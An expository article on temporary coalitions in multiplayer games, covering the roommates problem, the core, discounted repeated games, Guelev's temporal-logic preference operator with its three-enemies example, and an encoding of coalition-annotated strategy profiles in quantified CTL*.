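# Temporary coalitions in repeated multiplayer games

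## What is a temporary coalition, and what would make one stable?

In game theory, a coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly. A temporary coalition's agreement covers only the current step of a longer game, or a few steps, and does not bind the members afterwards. Cartels, lobbies and wartime alliances are often temporary in this sense. Their members have lasting aims of their own, join forces when that serves those aims, and part when it no longer does. Economists and logicians who study temporary coalitions ask when one can profitably break away from an existing arrangement, and what could deter it.

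A small puzzle about roommates shows much of the difficulty. Ann, Bella and Carol have to decide who lives with whom, and a room holds at most two people. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) uses the following payoffs. Each row lists one person's payoffs from living with each possible roommate or alone.

| | Ann | Bella | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 (alone) | 3 | 2 |
| **Bella** | 2 | 1 (alone) | 3 |
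| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | 1 (alone) |

All three prefer company to living alone, but their first choices form a circle in which Ann wants Bella, Bella wants Carol, and Carol wants Ann.

### Why no pairing lasts

At first, Ann and Bella live together and Carol lives alone. Bella would get 3 with Carol instead of 2 with Ann, and Carol would get 2 with Bella instead of 1 alone, so Bella moves in with Carol. Carol would then get 3 with Ann instead of 2 with Bella, and Ann would get 2 instead of 1 alone, so Carol moves in with Ann. Ann would then get 3 with Bella instead of 2 with Carol, and Bella would get 2 instead of 1 alone, so Ann and Bella move in together again, which returns all three to the first arrangement. Living separately isn't stable either, since any two of them would gain by sharing.

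In every pairing, one roommate has her favourite and the other has her second choice. The favourite of the roommate with her second choice is the person left without a roommate, who would take anybody. So there is always exactly one pair ready to break away.

Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, posed the original version with four boys. Three of them have favourites in a circle and all rank the fourth boy last, so whoever rooms with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two will agree to room with him. Rooming with the fourth boy corresponds to living alone in the example of Ann, Bella and Carol. The same paper shows that a stable set of couples always exists if every couple must have one member from each of two groups. In one of its examples, the first choices of three men and three women also run in a circle,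 yet there are three stable sets of marriages. Circular preferences are therefore not enough to prevent stability, and it also matters that any roommate can pair with any other.

### Coalitions, blocks and the core

The roommates example illustrates most of the standard terms. A player is anyone who makes choices in the game and cares how it turns out, and $N$ is the set of all players. A coalition $C$ is any non-empty subset of $N$, so three players can form seven coalitions, including those with only one player. A coalition structure $\pi$ divides $N$ into coalitions so that each player belongs to exactly one. Three players allow five such divisions, but the room holds only two people, so all three can't share. The remaining four are $ab|c$, $bc|a$, $ac|b$ and $a|b|c$, where $ab|c$ means that Ann and Bella share and Carol lives alone.

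The whole structure matters because a coalition's payoff can depend on how everyone else forms groups. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, calculate payoffs for three identical firms that sell in one market. If all three form a cartel, each earns 12. If one stays out and the other two stick together, the outsider earns 16 and the partners earn 8 each. If all three compete separately, each earns 9. A firm on its own therefore earns 16 or 9, depending on what the other two do.

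A coalition blocks a planned outcome when it can bring about another outcome that all its members prefer. Let $a$ be the plan, $v_i(a)$ player $i$'s payoff from it, and $E_C(a)$ the set of outcomes within the power of coalition $C$ when $a$ is the plan. Then $C$ blocks $a$ if

$$\text{there is some } a' \in E_C(a) \text{ with } v_i(a') > v_i(a) \text{ for every } i \in C.$$

The set $E_C(a)$ describes what a group $C$ can do when the plan is $a$. Suppose the plan is for Ann and Bella to share. Carol alone can change nothing, since nobody has to take her in. Bella alone can walk out, after which all three live alone. Bella and Carol together can also move in with each other, which would give both of them more.

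The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks:

$$\{a : \text{no coalition } C \text{ blocks } a\}.$$

For Ann, Bella and Carol it is empty.

An empty core rules out every arrangement, so it can't predict which one the players will end up with. Ray and Vohra make a related criticism of the classical theory, which uses a block only to rule out an outcome and ignores what happens next. Their three-firm example shows how this can mislead. One firm gains by leaving the full cartel, earning 16 instead of 12. But then either of the two remaining partners does better alone, earning 9 instead of 8, and once they split, the firm that left first also earns 9, which is less than it earned in the cartel. Bella fares even worse, because she leaves Ann for Carol and ends up living alone after the next block.

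Stability also depends on whose consent a move requires. *Stable marriage and roommate problems with individual-based stability* (2012) includes a weaker test, contractual individual stability, which counts a move as a threat only if a single player gains by changing groups and harms neither the group she leaves nor the group she joins. Ann and Bella's arrangement passes this test. Bella would like to join Carol, and Carol would accept her, but Ann would fall from 3 to 1. If roommates could veto each other's departure, every pairing would be stable. A temporary coalition offers no such protection after its term ends.

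### Dominant strategies

The core concerns what groups can do. A dominant strategy concerns one player, and it is a strategy that serves her at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else, then $s_i^*$ is dominant when

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \text{ for every } s_i \text{ and every } s_{-i}.$$

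Textbooks usually also require $s_i^*$ to do strictly better than each alternative in at least one case. MIT's *Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes, illustrates dominant strategies with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it gives a player 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

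The prisoner's dilemma has a dominant strategy for each player but an empty core. If both players defect, they would block as a coalition, since cooperating would raise their payoffs from 1 each to 5 each. If both cooperate, either one would block alone by defecting to get 6. If only one defects, the other would block by defecting too. This result relies on an assumption that Ali and Liu adopt for games of this type, that players outside the blocking coalition go on doing what they had planned to do.

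The roommates don't even have a dominant strategy. Suppose each writes down one name, and two people share if they name each other. If Bella writes "Ann", Ann should write "Bella". If Bella writes "Carol" and Carol writes "Ann", Ann should write "Carol", which gets her 2 instead of 1. Her best choice depends on what the others do, as it usually does in games. According to the MIT notes, few interesting games give players a strictly dominant strategy.

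### When the same players meet again

Now let the three choose afresh every month. The single month's problem is the stage game, and the repeated game consists of playing it again and again. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, gives the standard notation. The history at period $t$ is the record of everything up to that point,

$$h^t = (a^0, a^1, \dots, a^{t-1}),$$

where $a^0$ is what happened in the first period. A strategy for player $i$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that will never come about if everyone behaves as expected.

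Ali and Liu also record in the history the identity of any coalition that blocked, which the living arrangement alone may not reveal. If the plan was for Ann and Bella to share and all three end up alone, either Ann or Bella could have walked out, and anyone who wanted to punish her would need to know which of them it was.

Players in these models care less about later payoffs than about present ones. The discount factor $\delta$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. (With an interest rate $r$, it equals $1/(1+r)$.) Player $i$'s payoff from the whole repeated game is

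$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t v_i(a^t).$$

The factor $1-\delta$ keeps the total in the same units as a single month, so 3 every month comes to 3 overall. Someone who gets 3 this month and 2 every month after has a total of $3(1-\delta) + 2\delta$, which is 2.5 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and 2.1 when $\delta$ is 0.9. At $\delta = 0$ only the present month counts, so the roommates again face an empty core. At higher values they have something to lose later, which is why Ali and Liu look to future rewards and punishments to solve this problem.

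### Permanent and temporary coalitions

In a game with many periods, an agreement needs a duration. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (Guelev, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of coalition. Members of a permanent coalition share one objective for the entire future and one joint strategy for reaching it, which Guelev calls their "lifetime agenda". In a temporary coalition, members agree only on the joint action they will carry out while the coalition lasts, and each keeps her own long-run objective.

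If Bella and Carol's pact is permanent, Carol gets 2 every month, even though she would get 3 with Ann. If it covers only one month, Carol can go to Ann the next month, and Bella knows this when she signs. Ray and Vohra represent this difference by which players can still negotiate. When agreements are irreversible, a modeller has to mark each player as committed or uncommitted, and only uncommitted players can negotiate, whereas everyone can negotiate when agreements are temporary.

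Ali and Liu's breakaway groups are temporary. Partners can agree to block today, but they cannot commit to the agreements they will sign later. Ali and Liu contrast this with equilibrium concepts that Robert Aumann proposed in 1959 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1980. Under those concepts, a breakaway group can fix its behaviour for every future period, which makes it much closer to a permanent coalition and gives it more ways to upset a plan.

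With temporary coalitions, both the coalition structure (who allies with whom) and the agenda (what the alliance is for) can change from one step to the next. Either can change without the other. Two firms that keep their prices high together this year may form the same coalition next year with a new agenda, such as lobbying for a tariff. Or a third firm may replace one of the partners in the price agreement, so that the members change while the agenda stays the same. A complete description of play has to specify both the coalition structure and the agenda after every history.

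### Three ways the past can matter

Models of coalitions over time differ in how past play can affect later play, and a result from one kind of model may not hold in another.

In a repeated game, the past matters only through what players remember, because the same stage game comes back each period with the same options and payoffs. If Bella walked out on Ann in March, the rooms in April are the same as before. The only difference is that everyone knows what Bella did and may act on it.

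In other models, the past changes what is possible. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define a stochastic game as a collection of stage games in which the next game depends, perhaps partly by chance, on the current game and all the players' actions in it. A repeated game is the special case with only one stage game. Ali and Liu group the work of Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray with stochastic games because each period's outcome becomes the starting point for the next and limits what the players can choose. The roommates would be in this position if last month's pair held the lease and a newcomer needed their signatures to move in.

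Repeated games and processes of binding agreements suit different questions. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies a process of binding agreements and asks whether all the players end up in one coalition, called the grand coalition. It argues against using a repeated game for this because patient players can usually sustain a large set of payoffs, so the model predicts little, and because the analysis is about payoffs and doesn't directly address which coalitions form. A process of agreements gives sharper answers, but the modeller must assume a particular bargaining rule and structure of moves. Even with those assumptions, the answer may be incomplete. For one set of payoffs, the paper found only equilibria in which coalitions keep cycling, and could not determine whether there is also one that reaches the grand coalition.

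Unlike both, Guelev does not sum payoffs. Each player ranks entire plays, which are complete and possibly infinite courses of the game, according to properties such as "I survive throughout". Suppose Ann's aim is never to spend a month alone. If she were adding up discounted payoffs with $\delta = 0.9$, spending the first month alone instead of with Bella would lower her total by 0.2 out of a possible 3, and she might accept that in exchange for better company later. But if her aim concerns the whole play, she fails as soon as she spends one month alone, whatever happens later. If a player does not rank two plays against each other, Guelev treats them as equally good for her. The approach also allows for a changing world. In Guelev's games the players' joint move determines the next state, so a coalition that lasts one step can change what everyone can do from then on.

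## Why do players with lasting aims form alliances that do not last?

Allies can part even when neither has changed her aims. In Guelev's account, a player's ranking of whole plays stays the same throughout the game, but events settle some of the things she cares about. An ally who helped with those may be useless or dangerous for what remains.

### Aims about the whole future

Guelev writes objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about a single course of events. The formula $\Diamond p$, read "eventually $p$", is true if $p$ holds now or at some later moment. The formula $\Box p$, read "always $p$", is true if $p$ holds now and at every later moment. The symbols $\neg$ and $\wedge$ mean "not" and "and", so $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ never happens.

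Let $p_3$ stand for "player 3 perishes". Every complete play satisfies exactly one of $\Diamond p_3$ and $\Box\neg p_3$. During play, $\Diamond p_3$ is established as soon as player 3 perishes, but $\Box\neg p_3$ is not established as long as something could still kill her. So a player's aim of killing an enemy is complete once the enemy is dead, but her aim of staying alive is not complete until nothing can kill her.

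### Two enemies

In Guelev's example, player 1 is a sworn enemy of player 2 but cares even more about her own life. She sorts the possible plays into four kinds:

| Player 1's view | What happens | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | She perishes and her enemy survives | $\Diamond p_1 \wedge \Box\neg p_2$ |
| Second worst | Both perish | $\Diamond p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2$ |
| Second best | Both survive | $\Box\neg p_1 \wedge \Box\neg p_2$ |
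| Best | She survives and her enemy perishes | $\Box\neg p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2$ |

Her own survival always comes first, and her enemy's death matters only between plays that are equal in that respect.

Suppose player 2 has the same ranking with the roles swapped. Then the only preference they share is for both surviving over both perishing, which may be enough for a truce. Each of the other two outcomes is the best for one player and the worst for the other, so neither improves on a truce for both, and the players have nothing more to gain by acting together.

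### Three enemies

With a third sworn enemy there are eight outcomes, and it is easiest to write each as the set of players who perish. So $\{1,3\}$ means that players 1 and 3 perish at some point and player 2 never does, and $\varnothing$ means that everyone survives. The sign $<_1$ means that player 1 prefers what stands on its right. Guelev's diagram of her ranking consists of two chains and a link between them:

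$$\{1\} <_1 \{1,2\} <_1 \varnothing <_1 \{2\} <_1 \{2,3\}$$
$$\{1\} <_1 \{1,3\} <_1 \{1,2,3\} <_1 \{3\} <_1 \{2,3\}$$
$$\{1,2,3\} <_1 \varnothing$$

This is a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Two of the gaps look like slips. The diagram puts $\{2\}$ above $\varnothing$ but does not do the same for $\{3\}$, although player 1 hates both enemies. As a result it doesn't even rank $\{1,2\}$, where player 1 dies, below $\{3\}$, where she lives, and that contradicts the premise that her own life comes first. Two more comparisons, $\varnothing <_1 \{3\}$ and $\{1,2\} <_1 \{1,2,3\}$, fix this and treat the two enemies alike. The ranking is then

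$$\{1\} \;<_1\; \{1,2\},\ \{1,3\} \;<_1\; \{1,2,3\} \;<_1\; \varnothing \;<_1\; \{2\},\ \{3\} \;<_1\; \{2,3\}$$

where outcomes separated only by a comma are equally good for player 1.

Suppose all three players rank outcomes this way, each from her own point of view. Player 1 prefers $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ to universal survival. Player 2 prefers $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. The only outcome on both lists is $\{3\}$, so players 1 and 2 have only one joint project, to eliminate player 3 and no one else. Likewise, every other pair's only joint project is to eliminate the remaining player. No outcome is on all three lists, so the three players have no joint project.

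Any of the three pairs could therefore form, and the rankings do not determine which one will. They also do not determine whether a pair can kill the third player, which depends on the actions available in the game. Guelev specifies the alliances separately, using a strategy profile with temporary coalitions.

Once player 3 is dead, the alliance between players 1 and 2 has no further purpose. Player 1's best outcome is now $\{2,3\}$, the worst remaining outcome for player 2. Guelev remarks that relations between the two are "bound to sour afterwards".

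If player 1 helps to kill player 3 and then loses to player 2, the play ends in $\{1,3\}$, which she ranks below everyone surviving. Since she ranks whole plays, before joining the pact she has to consider what would happen after player 3's death. If she could foresee that player 2 would beat her, she would do better to leave player 3 alive. Players 1 and 2 can both gain from the pact only if it ends in a truce that holds once they no longer have a common enemy.

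### How a three-sided conflict becomes a two-sided one

Player 1's ranking gets shorter as events rule out some of the outcomes in it.

| What has happened | Outcomes still possible, from worst to best for player 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody has perished | {1} < {1,2}, {1,3} < {1,2,3} < ∅ < {2}, {3} < {2,3} |
| Player 3 has perished | {1,3} < {1,2,3} < {3} < {2,3} |
| Players 2 and 3 have perished | {1,2,3} < {2,3} |

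When player 3 dies, the outcomes in which she survives become impossible. Guelev calls these objectives forfeited. The four remaining outcomes all include her death, so it no longer affects their ranking. Removing the 3 from the second row leaves {1} < {1,2} < ∅ < {2}, which is the ranking for two enemies. When player 2 also dies, the only preference left is that player 1 would rather live than die. If only the other two players could have killed her, she is then safe.

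For this to work, the logic has to evaluate objectives from the beginning of the play. If player 3 died yesterday, "player 3 eventually dies" ($\Diamond p_3$) could be false when evaluated from today, because the death is no longer in the future. Guelev therefore writes $[\theta]$ for the objective $\theta$ evaluated at the start of the play, and defines it using operators that refer to the past. After player 3's death, $[\Diamond p_3]$ is true of every possible continuation, so it can be removed from any objective without changing which plays satisfy that objective.

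*Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) makes the same division with a preference automaton. The automaton's current state changes to track progress towards the goals, while its ranking of the states stays fixed. For the three enemies, the states would be the eight sets of dead players. Play starts at $\varnothing$, and each death moves the automaton to a larger set. After player 3's death, it is at $\{3\}$ and can reach only four of the eight states, but the ranking has not changed.

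### The preference operator

To reason about such rankings, Guelev adds an operator to the logic. The formula $\varphi <_i \psi$ says that player $i$ prefers every play that satisfies $\psi$ to every play that satisfies $\varphi$. More exactly, after a history $h$,

$$\varphi <_i \psi \ \text{ holds if } \ w <_i w' \text{ for all continuations } w \text{ of } h \text{ satisfying } \varphi \text{ and } w' \text{ of } h \text{ satisfying } \psi.$$

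Guelev traces the idea to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1963 book on the logic of preference. There are eight ways to define such an operator, depending on whether it covers all or only some of the plays on each side and whether it allows ties. Guelev uses the most demanding one.

The word "every" means that wanting something, other things being equal, is not enough to satisfy this operator. Player 1 wants player 3 dead, but the formula "player 3 survives $<_1$ player 3 perishes" is false at the start because player 1 could die with her.

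A comparison that is false at the start can also become true during the play. At first, player 1 doesn't prefer every play in which she survives and player 2 perishes to every play in which both survive. The former include $\{2\}$ and the latter include $\{3\}$, and she likes these equally because losing one enemy is as good as losing the other. After player 3's death, only $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are left to compare, and she prefers $\{2,3\}$. From then on she wants player 2 dead without qualification, although her ranking of plays has not changed.

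### The axioms

An axiom that Guelev labels P6 expresses the idea that players keep their preferences:

$$[\varphi] <_i [\psi] \;\Leftrightarrow\; \forall\Box\,([\varphi] <_i [\psi])$$

Here $\forall\Box$ means "now and at every later moment, however the play continues". Once a comparison between two objectives as they stood at the start is true, it stays true. A comparison that is false at first can become true later, as the example of players 1 and 2 shows, because exceptions can disappear as fewer plays remain possible.

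Another axiom lets a player simplify conditions. If player $i$ prefers every $\psi$-play to every $\varphi$-play, the preference still holds when either condition is narrowed. Two conditions that pick out the same continuations are therefore interchangeable, so a player can drop "player 3 perishes" once it has happened.

The transitivity axiom lets us infer $\varphi <_i \chi$ from $\varphi <_i \psi$ and $\psi <_i \chi$ only if some continuation still satisfies $\psi$. This unusual proviso prevents false conclusions from impossible outcomes. For example, after player 3 dies, no continuation satisfies "player 3 survives throughout", so any comparison involving this condition is vacuously true. Both "player 1 survives $<_1$ player 3 survives" and "player 3 survives $<_1$ player 1 perishes" would hold, and without the proviso they would imply that player 1 prefers dying to living.

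Under further axioms, no play is better than itself, and a preference about "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is equivalent to the same preference about each of $\varphi$ and $\psi$.

### Two completeness results

A set of axioms is complete if every statement that is true in all models can be derived from it. Guelev proves completeness relative to CTL\*, an established logic for statements about branching futures, such as "however things go, $p$ eventually happens". The proof takes for granted anything that CTL\* can establish without mentioning preferences, and the new axioms have to supply the rest.

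The first result applies when each player distinguishes only finitely many classes of plays, each defined by an LTL formula. Two plays belong to the same class if they compare the same way with every other play. Player 1 has six classes in the completed ranking of the three-enemy example. Under this condition, every formula that contains the preference operator has an equivalent in plain CTL\*. To find it, one lists the classes still possible under $\varphi$ and those still possible under $\psi$, and looks up each pair in the player's ranking. There are only finitely many pairs to check, so adding preferences doesn't make the logic undecidable.

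The assumption excludes some ordinary aims. A player who wants her enemy dead as early as possible ranks death at step 1 above death at step 2, and so on without end. Ann's discounted monthly payoffs can also add up to infinitely many different totals.

The second result drops the assumption and adds two axioms that split each objective into a part about the past and a part about the future. Every formula consistent with the axioms has a model with finitely many classes, so no formula covered by this result can force a player to make infinitely many distinctions. The result does not cover formulas of the form "there is a strategy such that", which Guelev needs to define the core and dominant strategies.

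Two of the axioms need repair before these results can hold as written. One involves a companion operator, whose formula is true when no $\psi$-play is better than any $\varphi$-play. Under this axiom, $\varphi <_i \psi$ is false whenever the companion formula is true. But if no continuation satisfies $\varphi$, both formulas are vacuously true, so the axiom needs a proviso like the one for transitivity.

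The other axiom, which only the second result uses, says that a comparison holds now if and only if it holds after every possible next step. Suppose the next step settles whether player 3 lives or dies, and the other two survive it. Either way, player 1 will then prefer outliving player 2 to both of them surviving. Yet she doesn't have that general preference now, because $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ are equally good. A comparison that holds now will still hold after the next step, but the converse fails. Guelev's extended abstract omits the proof of the second result, so it is hard to tell how much depends on the converse. The enemies example needs neither axiom.

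### Risk, intensity and changes of heart

Suppose player 1 thinks she has a nine in ten chance of surviving an attack on player 3. Her ranking of outcomes is not enough to decide whether to attack, because it does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. She would need both that information and the probabilities to weigh a likely gain against a small risk of death, and Guelev's games have no element of chance.

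Other models include some of the missing features. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) allows players to randomise and to leave some outcomes unranked, but its games have only two players, so they cannot form a coalition against a third. *How to Be Both Rich and Happy* combines numerical payoffs with goals that require a condition to hold eventually or always.

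Guelev's players also can't change their preferences, because an axiom keeps them fixed. For example, if players 1 and 2 become friends while fighting player 3, player 1 can't come to prefer that player 2 stay alive. In *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025) allow such changes by giving each player a separate ranking at every state of the game. They treat fixed aims as a special case called stable preferences, which they compare to what economists call time consistency. A player's preferences are stable if, whenever she would prefer one continuation to another on reaching a state, she already has that preference one step earlier.

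The two approaches can describe the same events differently. If player 1 attacks player 2 the day after their victory, her aims may have changed, or she may have wanted player 2 dead all along. We can't tell which from the attack alone. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to ally with her, because a hostile ally with fixed aims will turn at a predictable moment, when the common enemy is gone.

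## How can a coalition structure that changes at every step be described exactly?

Player 1's ranking of outcomes explains why she might help player 2 today and attack her tomorrow, but it doesn't record who is allied with whom at each moment. The usual logics of strategy have no symbol for these alliances, so Guelev adds them to the strategy profile, which ordinarily lists only what each player will do.

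### Permanent coalitions in alternating-time temporal logic

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a standard language for what groups of players can achieve over time. As Enqvist and Goranko (2022) recount in *The Temporal Logic of Coalitional Goal Assignments in Concurrent Multiplayer Games*, computer scientists first used it to specify and check computer systems that interact with an environment, and researchers on multi-agent systems gradually adopted it. The formula

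$$\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle\varphi$$

is true if the members of $C$ have a joint strategy that makes $\varphi$ true of the rest of the play, whatever the other players do. A narrower language, Coalition Logic, covers only what a group can secure in the very next step.

Suppose three players stand at a closed gate, with a raised drawbridge behind it. At each step, every player either pushes or rests. If players 1 and 2 both push at the gate, it opens and all three players move on to the bridge. If players 1 and 3 both push at the bridge, it comes down and all three cross to the far side, where nothing more happens. Otherwise, everyone stays where they are.

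This is a concurrent game, in which all players move at once and their joint move fixes the next state. Formally, a concurrent game consists of

$$\langle W,\ w_I,\ (Act_i)_{i\in N},\ o,\ V\rangle.$$

Here $W$ is the set of states (gate, bridge and far side), $w_I$ is the initial state (the gate), and $Act_i$ is the set of player $i$'s actions (push and rest). The outcome function $o: W\times Act_N\to W$ gives the next state for each state and joint move. With two actions each, three players have eight joint moves. $V$ specifies which basic statements are true in each state.

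At the gate, $\langle\langle\{1,2\}\rangle\rangle\Diamond\textit{far}$ is false, because players 1 and 2 can open the gate but player 3 can then rest at the bridge forever. The other two pairs can't get past the gate on their own, since that takes both player 1 and player 2. Only all three players together can guarantee a crossing.

But player 1 never needs more than one ally at a time. ATL's operator does not show this because its joint strategies cover the whole future, which makes $C$ a permanent coalition.

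Nesting the operator helps. With $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step", the formula

$$\langle\langle\{1,2\}\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\langle\langle\{1,3\}\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\textit{far}$$

is true at the gate. Players 1 and 2 can force a state from which players 1 and 3 can force a crossing. Guelev accepts that skilful combinations of this kind can express a good deal. But whoever writes the formula has to name the pairs and their order in advance, and the players outside the named pair may do anything at all. There is no room for a statement like "players 2 and 3 are currently allied, and this is their plan". Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Quantified CTL*, make a related criticism: ATL suits contests between two sides with opposite aims, whereas many games involve several players who each have their own.

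Strategy logic goes further by naming strategies. A formula can express that player 1 has a strategy $x$ such that, for every strategy $y$ of player 2, the resulting play has some property. Formulas can therefore compare a strategy profile with what would happen if someone deviated from it. But the basic objects of strategy logic are still the long-term strategies of individual players, and a list of these doesn't show which players chose theirs together.

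### Adding alliances to the profile

An ordinary strategy profile assigns a joint move to every history. Guelev's strategy profile with temporary coalitions assigns a joint move and a coalition structure:

$$s: W^+\to Act_N\times part(N).$$

$W^+$ is the set of finite sequences of states, and $part(N)$ is the set of all coalition structures. For three players these are $1|2|3$, $12|3$, $13|2$, $23|1$ and $123$.

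One profile for the game with the gate is as follows.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Coalition structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | push | push | rest | $12\mid 3$ |
| Bridge | push | rest | push | $13\mid 2$ |
| Far side | rest | rest | rest | $1\mid 2\mid 3$ |

If everyone follows it, the players are at the bridge after one step and on the far side after two. Player 1 is allied with player 2 for one step, with player 3 for the next, and with nobody after that. The agenda of $\{1,2\}$ is to open the gate.

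This profile depends only on the current state, but Guelev's definition allows a profile to depend on the whole history. A different profile could keep players 1 and 2 together for three attempts at the gate and then end their alliance. Like any strategy, a profile is also defined for histories that following it would never produce, such as one in which player 2 rested at the first step.

### Why the moves do not reveal the alliances

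Suppose players 1 and 2 both push at the gate. They may have agreed to, or each may have decided independently. The gate opens in either case, so an observer who sees only the moves can't tell whether they agreed. Guelev wants to separate a coalition's decision from "a coincidental collection of unrelated decisions".

One way to describe a changing coalition structure is to add the current alliances to the states of the game. Guelev instead leaves the game itself unchanged and treats the coalition structure as part of a hypothesis about how the players will behave. Extra marks on the game represent this hypothesis, so asking whether suitable alliances exist amounts to asking whether suitable marks exist.

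The language for such questions is quantified CTL\* (QCTL\*). It extends CTL\*, the logic of branching futures, with formulas of the form $\exists p\,\varphi$, which means "there is a way to mark states with $p$ that makes $\varphi$ true".

### The encoding, step by step

**The game can be unfolded into a tree.** The root is the gate at the start of play, and each joint move leads to a separate child, so the root has eight children. Two are copies of the bridge, reached when players 1 and 2 both push and player 3 either pushes or rests. The other six are copies of the gate. The second step produces 64 nodes.

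Each node of the tree stands for a complete history, including the moves. The state sequence "gate, gate" alone doesn't show whether player 1 or player 2 failed to push, but the node does. Separate nodes also allow different alliances on different visits to the same state.

Each action has a basic statement, such as "player 1 has just pushed", which is true at exactly the nodes immediately after that action.

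**Mark what each coalition does.** There is one variable $s_C$ for every subset $C$ of the players, which makes eight variables for three players. (The one for the empty set never marks anything.) A node carries the mark $s_C$ if $C$ was one of the profile's coalitions at the previous node and all its members made their prescribed moves. What the other players did makes no difference. In symbols, $s_C$ marks the set

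$$X_C=\{\,o^T(h,\ a_C\cup b)\ :\ s(h)=(a,\pi),\ C\in\pi,\ b\in Act_{N\setminus C}\,\},$$

where $o^T$ is the outcome function of the tree, $a_C$ is coalition $C$'s part of the joint move $a$, and $b$ is any move by everyone else.

At the gate, the example profile prescribes push, push, rest, with the structure $12|3$. The root's eight children get these marks:

| Moves of players 1, 2 and 3 | Marks on the resulting node |
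|---|---|
| push, push, rest | $s_{\{1,2\}}$ and $s_{\{3\}}$ |
| push, push, push | $s_{\{1,2\}}$ |
| push, rest, rest | $s_{\{3\}}$ |
| rest, push, rest | $s_{\{3\}}$ |
| rest, rest, rest | $s_{\{3\}}$ |
| push, rest, push | none |
| rest, push, push | none |
| rest, rest, push | none |

In the third row, player 1 pushed as planned, but the node has no mark for her coalition because her ally rested. If the profile had prescribed the same moves with everyone acting alone, this node would have the mark $s_{\{1\}}$. The marks therefore differ between two profiles that prescribe identical moves.

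**Put each player in exactly one coalition.** Guelev defines a formula $\tilde s_C$ which states that the marks on a node divide the members of $C$ into coalitions, with nobody left over and no coalition that includes both members of $C$ and outsiders. The definition is recursive:

$$\tilde s_C\ \Leftrightarrow\ \bigwedge_{D\cap C\neq\varnothing,\ D\setminus C\neq\varnothing}\neg s_D\ \wedge\ \Big(\big(s_C\wedge\bigwedge_{\varnothing\subsetneq D\subsetneq C}\neg s_D\big)\ \vee\bigvee_{\varnothing\subsetneq D\subsetneq C}\big(\tilde s_D\wedge\tilde s_{C\setminus D}\big)\Big).$$

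$\tilde s_C$ means that either $C$ as a whole is a coalition or $C$ splits into two parts that each meet the same requirement. Among the root's children, only the one reached by the actions push, push, rest satisfies $\tilde s_N$, because $N$ splits there into the coalitions $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$. So $\tilde s_N$ is true at a node exactly when everyone has just followed the profile.

Not every way of scattering marks over the tree represents a profile. Guelev therefore requires that

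$$\forall\Box\,\exists\bigcirc\,\tilde s_N\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{C\subseteq N}\forall\Box\Big(\forall\bigcirc\neg s_C\ \vee\bigvee_{a\in Act_C}\forall\bigcirc\,(s_C\Leftrightarrow\hat a)\Big),$$

where $\forall\bigcirc$ means "at every child", $\exists\bigcirc$ means "at some child", and $\hat a$ states that the members of $C$ have just made the joint move $a$. At every node, then, at least one child must show everybody following the profile. And if any child carries $s_C$, the children with that mark must be exactly those that one particular joint move of $C$ leads to.

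Guelev states that the markings which pass this test are exactly the ones that come from profiles, but one kind of marking seems to pass without coming from a profile. For example, we can add $s_{\{1\}}$ to the existing marks in the table at every child that player 1 reached by resting. The child for push, push, rest is unaffected, so the marking still passes. But player 1 now belongs both to $\{1,2\}$, which plans to push, and to $\{1\}$, which plans to rest. To rule this out, we can add the condition that two different coalitions that share a member can't both have marks among the children of the same node.

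### What a profile enforces, and what it enables a player to do

A profile $s$ enforces a goal $\varphi$ if the goal is met when everyone follows the profile:

$$\forall\big(\Box\bigcirc\,\tilde s_N\Rightarrow\varphi\big).$$

It enables player $i$ to achieve $\varphi$ if the goal is met whenever $i$'s own coalition carries out its agenda at every step, whatever the other coalitions do:

$$\forall\Big(\Box\bigcirc\bigvee_{C\ni i}s_C\Rightarrow\varphi\Big).$$

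The second requirement is stronger because it covers many more plays. Only one play from the root is consistent with the whole profile, but there can be infinitely many in which player $i$'s successive coalitions follow their part of it while other players deviate.

The example profile enforces $\Diamond\textit{far}$, since everyone crosses if everyone follows it. It also enables player 1 to reach the far side. Her coalition with player 2 opens the gate even if player 3 misbehaves, and her coalition with player 3 lowers the bridge even if player 2 misbehaves. The profile doesn't enable player 2 to cross, because once the gate is open, player 2 has no coalition partner, and players 1 and 3 might not push. Player 3 has a similar problem at the gate.

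Changing the alliances changes these answers, even if all the moves stay the same, because the coalition structure determines whose cooperation each player can count on. If all three players act alone throughout, the profile still enforces a crossing but enables nobody to achieve it. If all three form a single coalition throughout, the profile enables each of them to cross.

Guelev points out that player $i$'s partners may have no interest in the coalitions to which a profile assigns them. In the example, player 2 has to help open the gate with no guarantee of crossing the bridge. Whether she would agree depends on her preferences and on the solution concept.

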